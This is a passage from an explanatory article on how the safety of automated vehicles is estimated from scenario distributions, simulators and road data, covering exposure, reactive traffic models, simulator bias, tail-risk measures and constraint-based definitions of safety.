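| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |

The order of the scenarios can make a large difference. For an aircraft that starts near the line at any heading, the figure is 37% if the bright stretch comes first and 57% if the dark stretch does, probably because the aircraft has time to straighten up in good light before the dark stretch begins.

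Watson and colleagues also modelled a small race car on tracks made of left turns, right turns and straights. From a good start, the car had up to a 34% chance of failing on four left turns in a row, and up to 51% on a right turn, two straights and a left turn. Replacing that final left turn with a right turn cut the figure to 6%, so most of the 51% must come from the left turn. The first three segments apparently leave the car badly placed for it. The figure for the same track is also about 51% if the car starts on the far right, so the original start hardly matters by the final turn, although the car's state at the end of the previous segment does. They warn against taking the absolute figures literally, because the models are highly simplified.

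If nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, an analyst can look for a condition on the starting states that still holds among the runs that survive each scenario. If the probability of failure in each scenario is at most ε under that condition, the probability of failure over any k scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For tracks of right turns and straights, the researchers found such a condition with an ε of 0.13, which limits the probability of failure over four segments to 43%. This limit is cautious, since the exact calculation gives at most 7% for four right turns from a good start. Adding left turns raises ε to 0.74 and the limit for four segments to 99.5%, which is too high to be useful.

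*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues, 2026) chains scenarios using simulated runs. It runs each scenario separately, then uses importance sampling to reweight the runs so that they match the states in which the previous scenario would have left the car. For example, a tester might start half the runs at a junction at 5 metres per second and half at 15, and find crash probabilities of 1% and 4%. The unweighted average is 2.5%. If 90% of cars arrive at the higher speed, the slower runs get a weight of 0.2 and the faster runs 1.8, and the average becomes 3.7%.

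The researchers compared this method with direct simulation on seven combinations of straights, curves, junctions and roundabouts. For a rule against driving too slowly for too long, all seven estimates were within about five percentage points of the direct result. The worst error they mention, for a different requirement, was nearly 12 points, which they attribute to a mismatch between where one scenario ended and the next began. None of their requirements concerned crashes, so the results do not show how well the method works for rare failures, when a few heavily weighted runs could dominate the estimate. The method also assumes that the controller has no memory. A car that stores information about a cyclist from the previous street would violate this assumption unless the state included that information.

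### The car influences which scenarios it meets

Because a car's own driving helps decide which scenario comes next, He and colleagues make the distribution depend on the system as well as its surroundings:

θ = ∫ h(x) p(x; system, surroundings) dx

The system can also change how a scenario unfolds. *Towards Interactive Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2024) describes a simulation in which the tested car and another vehicle are both about to cross a junction. As the researchers made the tested car give more weight to efficiency, the other vehicle changed from rushing ahead to giving way.

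This dependence can reverse a comparison between two cars. In the invented example below, car A handles tight cut-ins better than car B but encounters five times as many.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Crash probability per tight cut-in | 1% | 2% |
| Tight cut-ins per 1,000 miles | 10 | 2 |
| Crashes per 1,000 miles | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One crash in | 10,000 miles | 25,000 miles |

B is twice as likely to crash in any one tight cut-in, yet it crashes in them 60% less often per mile. A tester who stages the same cut-ins for both cars would rank A as safer. Multiplying the results by a shared exposure rate would not change the ranking, because A would still have half as many crashes as B. Myers and Saigol use the exposure of "a typical vehicle" in their pass/fail method. This sets the same target for every manufacturer, but B gets no credit for avoiding cut-ins.

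The comparison also has to cover the other scenario types. B may meet few cut-ins because it follows the vehicle ahead too closely for anyone to move in between, which would put it in more danger when that vehicle brakes hard. If hard braking causes 0.08 crashes per 1,000 miles for B and 0.01 for A, the totals are 0.12 for B and 0.11 for A, so A is slightly safer overall.

### Replaying recorded traffic

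Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so every other vehicle moves exactly as it did when recorded. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would be the closest match to real driving if the tested car also moved exactly as the recorded car did. Once the tested car leaves that path, the other vehicles still respond to where the recorded car was.

Li and colleagues measured the effect by running four driving programs with replayed traffic and then with traffic that brakes for the car. They counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table shows how many of the 656 paired runs had each kind of collision.

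| | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The tested car's fault | 113 | 139 |

In 98% of the not-at-fault collisions under replay, another vehicle ran into the back of the tested car. Only 6% followed hard braking, so most happened because the vehicle behind was repeating its recorded movements. The researchers also say that replay under-counts the collisions the tested car causes, but the evidence is weak because the rise from 113 to 139 was not statistically significant. The four programs ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although the differences between neighbouring programs were too small to be reliable.

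Sorting collisions by fault removes many of the false ones, but replay still gives every tested car the exposure of the driver in the recording. Cars A and B would meet the same cut-ins, because the other vehicles would move over at the recorded moments even if B had left them no room. Replay therefore can't show that B meets fewer cut-ins.

### Simulating whole trips with reactive traffic

A simulation of whole trips with reactive traffic, such as the Michigan group's Driving Intelligence Test, needs no separate exposure rate. Its crash rate is accurate only if the simulated drivers respond to the car as real drivers would.

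Zhang and colleagues tested this ability in six traffic models that had learned from recorded driving. They built 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car leaves its recorded path in a way that requires others to react but leaves them a reasonable chance of avoiding a collision. With replayed traffic, 83% of these scenarios ended in a collision with the car. The learned models did much better, but even with the best one, the simulated driver was at fault in an average of 0.14 collisions per scenario.

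Those models had looked much safer in the usual test, in which the model controls every vehicle, including the tested car. One model, SMART, caused 0.0125 collisions per scenario in that test and 0.142 when the car moved independently, about 11 times as many. The more difficult situations may explain part of the increase. But a model that controls every vehicle can also coordinate them to avoid collisions, which it cannot do with a car it does not control. A close match to recorded traffic is therefore weak evidence that simulated drivers will react well to a new car.

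The choice of traffic model can also change the result of a test. When Li and colleagues replaced their reactive traffic with a few vehicles that followed a standard car-following formula, the collision outcome changed in about half of the runs. It changed in only 5% to 6% of runs when they repeated the test with the original traffic. UniAD's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 with the replacement traffic. The replacement altered both the amount of traffic and its behaviour, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

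Simulated drivers may also become less realistic as a run goes on. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared driving models trained among reactive vehicles with models trained among vehicles replayed from recordings. Reactive training did more than 23% better in the first second of a run, but replay training did better between four and six seconds. An equal mixture was the most reliable overall. A mixture that works for training may not suit safety tests, however. *Scene-Extrapolation* (2024) reports that combining replayed vehicles with reactive ones usually fails in complex traffic.

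### Measuring each car's exposure

An assessor can also measure how often a particular car meets each type of scenario on the road, then use staged tests to measure how often it crashes in them. This takes far less driving than counting crashes. In 2,000 miles, car A would meet about 20 tight cut-ins and car B about four, which would usually be enough to show that their exposures differ. Estimating each car's encounter rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 encounters, or 10,000 miles for A and 50,000 for B. Waiting for 100 crashes in tight cut-ins would take a million miles for A and 2.5 million for B.

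The assessor also needs each car's distribution of gaps and speeds within a scenario type, since one car may face tighter cut-ins than the other. The measurements go out of date when a software update changes how the car follows or merges, and they may not apply in another city.

Measured exposure can also be used to check simulated traffic. If car A meets ten tight cut-ins per 1,000 miles on the road but only three in the simulator, the simulated drivers are not behaving around it as real drivers do. Cut-ins are common enough to reveal the difference long before the car has had enough crashes to compare. The check is more informative with two cars that drive differently. A simulator tuned to produce the right number of cut-ins for A might still produce the wrong number for B if its drivers do not respond realistically to the smaller gaps that B leaves.

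## What if the distribution or the simulator is wrong?

A very small average hazard depends on probabilities that nobody can measure precisely. In the running example, doubling the share of pedestrian scenarios from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000 raised the average by almost half, from 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.09 × 10⁻⁶.

Statisticians can measure the gap between an assumed distribution p and the true one p′ by the *total variation distance*:

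TV(p, p′) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − p′(x)| dx

This is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, one ten-thousandth moves from ordinary following to pedestrian scenarios, so the distance is 10⁻⁴. If the hazard score lies between 0 and 1, the distance limits the error in the average:

|θ′ − θ| ≤ TV(p, p′)

The error reaches this limit if the car crashes in every scenario that p makes too rare and in none that p makes too common. In the example, the limit is 10⁻⁴, about 48 times the average. The actual error is a hundredth of the limit, because the car crashes in one pedestrian scenario in 100. An assessor who relied on the limit alone would need a distance below 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ to be sure that θ was right to within 10%.

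Published comparisons are much coarser. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses total variation distance to compare generated crashes with real ones across five broad categories. Liu and colleagues also compare only crash types when they tune simulated traffic, so the scenarios within each type can still differ from real ones.

For small averages, it is more useful to limit the ratio of each scenario's true probability to the probability the assessor assumed. If no ratio exceeds c, the true average is at most c times the estimate. Doubling the pedestrian share gives c = 2, so θ could not exceed 4.18 × 10⁻⁶. He and colleagues suggest estimating such ratios to bound the error from a wrong model of the surroundings. The method gives no limit if the assessor left out a scenario that occurs in reality, because its ratio is infinite.

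### Why more tests do not help

Running more tests narrows the confidence interval around the wrong average, because every test draws from the same wrong distribution. If the true average is 3.09 × 10⁻⁶ but the simulator uses the old pedestrian share, 48 million tests would typically give a 95% confidence interval of 1.68 to 2.50 × 10⁻⁶. With 4.8 billion tests, the interval would typically be 2.05 to 2.13 × 10⁻⁶, and neither interval contains the true average.

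The same applies to errors in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and warned that tests which share a modelling error are not independent evidence.

### Scenarios missing from the catalogue

If a million recorded scenarios all fit the catalogue, up to about three in a million scenarios may still fall outside it, by the 3/θ rule. If the example car crashed in all of those, its average hazard would be about 5.09 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.09 × 10⁻⁶. To keep this possible error below 10% of the average, the assessor would need about 14 million recorded scenarios, or seven million miles of driving, with every scenario fitting the catalogue.

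Experts are likely to leave gaps in their descriptions. Christensen and colleagues point out that the range of a single parameter can be obvious, but its links with other parameters are almost impossible to define in advance, for example when they depend on the weather. A catalogue might therefore include heavy rain and low sun but omit scenarios that have both.

### Conditions that change after release

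Even an accurate distribution goes out of date. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and cars of the same model can also be used very differently. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, adds that an average gives developers a reason to concentrate on the most common driving conditions and do less about rare ones. The car then meets its target only as long as the rare conditions stay rare. Popov cites the Fukushima nuclear plant as an extreme case of discounting rare events, because its risk assessment covered tsunamis but treated extreme ones as too unlikely to justify a very high seawall.

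Popov's own model divides the domain into driving conditions and uses the familiar sum θ = Σ θᵢpᵢ, where θᵢ is now the crash probability per mile in condition i and pᵢ is the share of miles driven in it. The model treats both as uncertain and updates them separately:

- A Beta distribution describes the assessor's belief about each θᵢ. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of crashes and crash-free miles already observed. After r crashes in N miles, they become α + r and β + N − r, and the expected crash probability is α/(α + β).
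- A Dirichlet distribution describes the belief about the mix. It has one parameter aᵢ for each condition, which works like a count of miles already driven there. After Nᵢ more miles it becomes aᵢ + Nᵢ, and the expected share is aᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters.

In Popov's invented example, five cars each drive 100 miles without a crash. The starting beliefs about all five are the same, but the third car drives 45 of its miles in the most dangerous condition.

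| Condition | Expected crash probability per mile at the start | Expected share at the start | Miles driven by car 3 | Car 3's expected share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 10% | 45 | 27.5% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 10% | 30 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 40% | 7 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 30% | 9 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 10% | 9 | 9.5% |

With these parameters, the expected crash probability at the start is 0.0023 per mile. After 100 miles without a crash, it rises to 0.0030 for car 3. The crash-free miles slightly lower the estimated crash probability for each condition, but the shift towards condition 1 raises the overall figure by more.

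Car 3's figure can also be calculated from its own mix and the crash record of the whole fleet, as Popov recommends. It is then 0.0026, because the fleet has driven 127 crash-free miles in condition 1, compared with car 3's 45. By the same method, the figure is 0.0019 for car 1 and 0.0025 for the fleet as a whole. A manufacturer who looked only at the fleet average would not see that car 3 is about 36% more likely to crash per mile than car 1.

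The mix changes this quickly because the starting belief about it has the same weight as only 100 miles of driving, so the next 100 miles count equally. An assessor with more confidence in the original mix would see a smaller change. Popov invented the figures after finding no accident database in the United States, Britain or Germany with enough detail. The invented crash probabilities are about a thousand times those of human drivers. For a realistically safe car, a few hundred crash-free miles would barely alter the crash probabilities, so nearly all of the change would come from the mix.

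The model also treats the crash probabilities in different conditions as independent, but a single fault, such as a poor braking policy, could cause crashes in several conditions. When Popov gave the five crash probabilities a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the overall figure roughly doubled. The expected value stayed the same, but a very bad result became more likely.

### Driving outside the domain

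An average over the domain leaves out what happens outside it, but a car approved for dry roads may still meet snow. Popov suggests treating "outside the domain" as one more condition in the sum. For example, one scenario in 10,000 might fall outside the domain. If the car fails to notice in 10% of these and crashes in 1% of the cases it fails to notice, these scenarios add 10⁻⁷ to the average. If the car never notices, they add 10⁻⁶, which is almost half of the example car's average within the domain.

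The contribution therefore depends on how well the car recognises the boundary. Christensen and colleagues' data-based description of a domain is partly meant for this. They place a bell-shaped function around each recorded condition and combine the functions into a score between 0 and 1. A new condition counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. They set the threshold using held-out records so that the monitor wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of conditions. They also narrow the functions until every condition known to be outside scores well below the threshold.

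The threshold limits false alarms, but how often the monitor misses a real exit from the domain depends on how well the recorded conditions define the domain's boundary, and records of conditions outside it may be scarce. Missed exits also distort later estimates, because the car will count any crash in the snow under one of the conditions inside its domain.

### Does the simulator give the same risk as the road?

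A simulator can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether it is gentler or harsher than the real world. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 179 of their 235 studies tried to reduce the differences between simulation and reality. Only 34 measured safety outcomes, and 26 of those measured collision rates. Many of the others compared images or speeds, which may matter little for safety. More realistic images can leave the car's driving unchanged, but if the car only just brakes in time, a small timing error can turn a near-miss into a crash.

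Zhao and colleagues propose a direct check on the risk estimate. The tester runs comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator, calculates the failure rate in each, and tests whether the two rates agree within a tolerance ε at a chosen confidence level. In their example, a failure is a near-miss, the tolerance is 0.02 and the required confidence is 95%.

The car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 0.0225. The simulated rate is lower by 0.0115. The standard error of this difference combines the sampling errors of both tests:

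√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

If the observed rates were the true ones and the tester repeated both tests, the two results would fall within 0.02 of each other with probability of about 0.83. The simulator therefore fails the check.

To decide what to do next, Zhao and colleagues split the discrepancy into three parts:

θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ)

Here θₛ and θᵣ are the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, and hats mark their estimates. The outer terms are sampling errors, which shrink with more tests. The middle term is the *simulator bias*, which changes only if someone changes the simulator.

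The tester first doubles the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and finds 102 near-misses, which raises the probability of agreement to 0.91. The improvement is mostly luck, since the additional 2,000 runs produced 57 near-misses, against 45 in the original 2,000. If the simulated rate had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only from 0.83 to 0.84, and unlimited simulation only to 0.85, because about 86% of the variance comes from the 500 road scenarios.

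The tester then improves the simulator and finds 58 near-misses in 2,000 new runs. The difference falls to 0.005 and the probability of agreement rises to about 0.951, so the simulator just passes. In a final run of 50,000 scenarios, it produces 1,415 near-misses, a rate of 0.0283 with a 95% interval of about 0.0269 to 0.0298.

That narrow interval is for the simulator's rate, and it excludes the observed road rate of 0.034. Allowing for the tolerance of 0.02, the road rate could be from about 0.008 to 0.048. The 500 road scenarios alone give a narrower range, from 0.018 to 0.050. When the tolerance is more than half the size of the rate, the simulator adds little to the road data, and Zhao and colleagues note that relative error often matters more in real safety cases. A tester who adjusts the simulator to match one road sample should also check it against a new one.

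Crashes are much harder to check than near-misses. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so the check can pass a simulator that misses them too. The example car has a 99.9% chance of completing 500 road scenarios without a crash. A simulator in which cars could never crash would match a crash-free record perfectly, but 500 crash-free scenarios rule out only crash probabilities above about 0.006. The normal approximation behind the calculation also breaks down when failures are rare. So although failing the check is informative, passing it proves little without other evidence for the simulator, such as the quality of its physical models.

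Two equal rates can also come from different failures. The check treats errors in both directions alike, though missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a later version could be stricter about missed dangers.

### Correcting the simulator with paired tests

Instead of asking whether a simulator is good enough, testers can measure its bias and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms. They run a small number n of tests in the real world, recreate each one in the simulator, and run a much larger number N of other scenarios in simulation only. The corrected estimate is

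θ̂ = average of the N simulated results + average of (real result − simulated result) over the n pairs

For example, a car might have a near-miss rate of 2.25% in 50,000 simulated scenarios. In 500 paired tests, each run both on the road and in the simulator, ten scenarios produce a near-miss in both, seven only on the road, and two only in the simulator. The correction is (7 − 2)/500, or one percentage point, so the estimate becomes 3.25%. Its standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 from the road tests alone. Road tests alone would need about 900 runs to reach the same precision.

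This works only if the simulator fails in mostly the same scenarios as the real car. If the 17 road near-misses and 12 simulated ones had all occurred in different scenarios, the correction would be the same, but its standard error would be 1.1 points, larger than without the simulator. In Badithela and colleagues' experiments, the method reduced the number of real tests needed by 20% to 25%. They also describe a case where the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

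*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated results less weight when they predict the real ones poorly, which reduces the risk that they make the estimate worse. With plentiful simulation, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so 19 road tests combined with simulation give the same precision as 100 road tests alone. Luo and colleagues tried the method on autonomous driving and a four-legged robot, and report that it needed markedly fewer real tests for the same precision. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for such combined estimates that remain valid even if the tester checks the results repeatedly and stops once they are precise enough.

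Paired tests correct the simulator's bias only for conditions the road tests represent, so pairs from summer driving won't correct errors in how the simulator models ice. They also do little to correct bias in estimates of very rare crashes. If none of 500 pairs contains a crash on the road or in the simulator, the estimated correction is zero, whatever the true bias. Luo and colleagues say that measuring extreme outcomes is critical to validation but was not the focus of their work.

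### Worst cases over plausible distributions

An assessor who cannot settle on one distribution can report the range of averages across several plausible ones. If the pedestrian share lies between 0.5 and 3 in 10,000, and ordinary following makes up the difference, the example car's average lies between 1.59 and 4.09 × 10⁻⁶. That whole range is below a safety threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the uncertainty would not affect the decision. If the threshold were 3 × 10⁻⁶, the assessor would have to find out whether the share is above 1.9 in 10,000.

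Control engineers have automated this approach for whole families of distributions. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) gives a way to calculate the lowest probability of staying safe when the distribution of disturbances could be any member of a given set. In *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026), Cherenson, Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea to a controller that can switch to a safer backup. Their set contains every distribution within a chosen *Wasserstein distance* of the observed one. This distance depends on how much probability moves and how far, so shortening a gap by a centimetre counts for less than shortening it by a metre. The controller compares the failure rate in sampled runs with a threshold adjusted for the chosen distance. The researchers tested the method on models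 of a simple vehicle, a racing car and a fighter jet.

For very rare events, the worst case can be too pessimistic to use. In the cut-in example, the car crashes when the gap is under two metres, which happens once in 100,000 cut-ins. Suppose that another one in 1,000 cut-ins has a gap of between two and five metres, spread evenly. Shortening all of these gaps to just under two metres would reduce them by 1.5 metres on average, but would reduce the average gap over all cut-ins by only 1.5 millimetres. A set of distributions that allows for an average error this small would therefore include one in which the car crashes about 100 times as often. An assessor needs evidence about the short gaps themselves to rule out that distribution.

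### Monitoring and re-estimation

A manufacturer can detect a change in the mix of scenarios much sooner than a change in the crash rate. The example car meets a pedestrian on the road about once in 5,000 miles. Over 50,000 miles, a fleet would average ten such encounters, or 20 if they had become twice as common. If the manufacturer raised an alarm at 16 or more, it would have an 84% chance of detecting the doubling and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting the doubling from crashes, with the same two chances, would take roughly nine million miles.

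The monitor has to track the scenarios that matter for safety. Doubling the pedestrian share produces a total variation distance of 10⁻⁴. Changing 0.1% of scenarios from ordinary following to cut-ins would produce ten times that distance but raise the average hazard by about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the increase from doubling the pedestrian share. An alarm based on overall distance would therefore react more strongly to the less dangerous change. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the relevant changes they miss, their false alarms and how long they take to respond.

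Once the manufacturer knows the new shares, it can recalculate θ from the existing crash probabilities without repeating the tests. Popov proposes the same approach for a region where the cars have not yet driven, using data on human drivers there to estimate the mix. The approach does not work for conditions the fleet has never encountered, such as polar weather for cars that have driven only in mild climates. The recalculated θ can also be wrong if the scenarios within a type have changed. For example, if the additional pedestrians are mostly children running out between parked cars, the old crash probability of 1% may be far too low.

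A software update can change the crash probabilities, and a new sensor model can change the simulator's bias. Zhao and colleagues recommend repeating the agreement check as road data accumulate after release. Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, so Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which earlier results still apply. They propose comparing these methods with full retesting by counting the physical tests saved and the important disagreements between simulator and road that are missed.

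## Is a low average enough to call a system safe?

A low average hazard is evidence that a system does little harm overall, but the standards and regulations for automated driving generally require more. The average can fall while one group of people faces more danger than before. It can also stay low when a rare fault threatens a whole fleet at once, or when the few remaining crashes are ones that any careful driver would have avoided. Critics mostly want to keep the average and add conditions to it, and several of the conditions they propose still require a distribution of scenarios.

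### Safety as a set of constraints

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting every one of a set of *safety constraints*. A constraint is a limit that stakeholders, including the people who might be harmed, place on the system's risk or on some other aspect of the system. One constraint can be a limit on total risk, so a low average may be necessary. But a car that achieves a low average and breaks another constraint is not acceptably safe.

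Safety is usually defined more narrowly. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In practice, manufacturers list the hazards and reduce the risk from each to an acceptable level, but the standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. Ten thousand hazards that each cause 10⁻¹¹ deaths per hour would look negligible individually, but together they would cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the EU's indicative limit. An average over the whole domain is better than hazard-by-hazard limits in this respect because it includes the combined risk from all the hazards.

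Koopman and Widen object that totals omit some harms and hide others. By August 2023, emergency services in San Francisco had reported 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. In many such cases, the car stopped because it could not handle the situation. Stopping lowers the chance of a crash but may block a fire engine, and it would count as a success in a crash/no-crash score. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had hurt someone, though people can die when a fire engine is delayed.

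One reply is that the analyst should include a separate expected severity for blocking a fire engine in the score. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is practical, because car developers usually lack the resources to trace every effect on surrounding traffic and public services. They would instead write a rule that the car must leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates. A tester can check such a rule without estimating how much harm a delay does. But a fixed rule can be wrong in some cases, such as when people are standing in the only space the car could pull into.

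Traffic law raises a similar problem. One manufacturer programmed its driving system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a recall in the United States. Koopman and Widen expect that even if a study found that rolling stops improved safety overall by preventing rear-end collisions, people would still find the risk unreasonable, because the manufacturer would have automated a breach of the law. Rolling stops also remove the protection that a full stop gives a pedestrian whom the software has missed, since the car rolls through only when its software finds the junction clear. But Koopman and Widen accept that a car sometimes has to break ordinary road conventions to let an emergency vehicle pass, so constraints of this kind need explicit exceptions.

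They present their definitions as the start of a discussion, and leave open how to choose when two constraints conflict.

### Danger concentrated on one group

The hardest conflict is between the total harm and how it is distributed among people. Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, design 1 does this in a region that now has 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians. Design 2 drives more slowly near pedestrians, which leaves everyone else somewhat worse off.

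| | Today | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Other deaths | 80 | 10 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 55 |

A defender of averages can reply that banning design 1 would prevent 20 pedestrian deaths a year but lead to 70 other deaths. This argument is strong if the only alternative to design 1 is today's traffic, and anyone who counts all deaths equally should probably accept it in that case. It is weaker if design 2 is available. The average still favours design 1, by five lives a year, but a constraint against raising pedestrian deaths favours design 2. The disagreement is then about whether saving five more lives a year justifies moving danger from people in cars to people on foot, who get little of the benefit.

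EU law seems to use total risk as the test. The European Commission's 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users", compared with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Design 1 would pass under a literal reading of this definition. ISO 26262 leaves more room to reject the design, because it calls a risk unreasonable if society's moral concepts make that risk unacceptable in the context.

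An assessor can check for concentrated danger by using the same formula with a score that counts only pedestrian deaths. This takes more evidence because pedestrians account for a fifth of deaths in the example. At the US death rate for human drivers, the 3/θ rule would require about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death, compared with 275 million miles without a death of any kind.

Danger can also be concentrated in one place. Eleven of the 74 incidents in San Francisco happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The area is one of the busiest for emergency calls in the United States, so the count alone does not show that robotaxis behaved worse there than elsewhere. Incidents per emergency call would be a fairer test of the cars. Koopman and Widen are partly concerned that the companies chose to keep testing in a district where interference was likely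 to do the most harm.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

Two systems can have the same average and very different worst cases. Suppose fleet A causes ten deaths every year. Fleet B causes two deaths in most years, but one year in 50, a faulty software update disables the brakes of many cars at once, and 402 people die that year. Both fleets average ten deaths a year.

| Deaths per year | Fleet A | Fleet B |
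|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 2 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of years | 10 | 162 |
| Worst year | 10 | 402 |

Wang and Chapman call a method that uses only the mean *risk-neutral*, and say its main limitation is that it ignores every other feature of the distribution. The opposite approach is to judge a system by its most harmful outcome. They consider this suitable when engineers can reliably bound the disturbances, the bounds will not change unexpectedly, and the resulting controller is not too cautious to use. It has worked very well in aerospace. It is less suited to traffic, because a car that guarded against the worst imaginable cut-in could hardly move.

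*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between the two. At level α, it is the mean of the worst 1 − α of outcomes. If Z is the harm, then

CVaR_α(Z) = min over c of { c + E[max(Z − c, 0)]/(1 − α) }

E is the mean. A value of c that gives the minimum is the α-quantile, the level of harm that outcomes exceed with probability at most 1 − α. When α is 0, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1, it approaches the worst case.

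For fleet B with α = 0.95, the worst five years in a typical century are two with 402 deaths and three with two. Their mean is (2 × 402 + 3 × 2)/5, or 162. The formula gives the same answer with c = 2, since 2 + (0.02 × 400)/0.05 = 162. The 95th percentile alone would be misleading. The catastrophe happens in only 2% of years, so it lies beyond that percentile, and fleet B looks five times safer than fleet A.

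Someone who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to prefer fleet A. If fleet A killed 11 people a year instead of ten, choosing it to avoid the catastrophe would mean 100 more deaths per century. A planner might still choose it, perhaps because hospitals could not treat hundreds of casualties in a day, but would have to justify the extra deaths.

Scenario tests would not distinguish the two fleets. If both drive the same distance, their deaths per scenario are equal in the long run, and they differ only in whether the deaths happen together. Testers who draw scenarios independently and run one car at a time never see many cars fail at once, but such failures do occur. Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings of robotaxis, including one that the operator attributed to a concert overloading the nearby mobile phone network. Their definition of risk therefore covers patterns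 of losses as well as single losses.

CVaR also adds nothing if the tail is much larger than the set of dangerous scenarios. The car in the running example crashes in 2.09 × 10⁻⁶ of scenarios. If a crash scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, the worst 5% of scenarios include every crash and many uneventful drives, so CVaR is θ/0.05, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁵, and would rank any two such cars exactly as θ does. Narrowing the tail to the worst one in a million scenarios and scoring crashes by severity would make CVaR the mean severity of roughly the worst half of the car's crashes. That is more useful, but a tester would need to observe many crashes to estimate it.

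### A separate limit for each kind of harm

Another way to stop minor and severe harms from being traded against each other is to give each its own limit. The *quantitative risk norm*, a method for automated driving, does this in two steps. The assessor first sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as minor injury or death. The developer then lists types of incident and gives each one a frequency budget. If bᵢ is the budget for incident type i, sᵢⱼ is the share of those incidents that end in consequence j, and fⱼ is the limit for that consequence, the budgets must satisfy

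Σ sᵢⱼ bᵢ ≤ fⱼ for every class j

In an invented example, the limits per hour of driving are 10⁻⁵ for minor injuries, 10⁻⁶ for serious injuries and 10⁻⁷ for deaths.

| Incident type | Budget per hour | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed collision with a vehicle | 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 2% | 0.1% |
| High-speed collision with a vehicle | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 40% | 40% | 10% |
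| Total per hour | | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |

All three totals are within their limits. An assessor could instead use a single average, scoring a minor injury as 1, a serious injury as 10 and a death as 100. If the developer then eliminated low-speed collisions, the average harm per hour would fall by 8 × 10⁻⁶. The developer could allow another 8 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour and have the same average as before. Deaths would rise to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the risk norm's limit regardless of how many minor injuries the car prevents.

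The permitted total grows with the number of functional scenarios under Myers and Saigol's method. The norm instead has a fixed total that the developer divides among incident types, so adding a type means allotting less to another.

A pedestrian's death and a passenger's count towards the same limit, so the norm does not protect pedestrians as a group unless they are given a separate class. The norm also multiplies the evidence needed. Showing that pedestrian collisions stay within their budget would take about 7.5 million hours of driving without such a collision.

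### Crashes a careful driver would have avoided

Some crashes look inexcusable however rare they are. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back of an articulated bus because its software was tracking the front half and ignoring the rear. In a more serious case, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck them too. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a car should locate a person it has just hit before it moves again. A crash like this is so rare that it would barely change an average.

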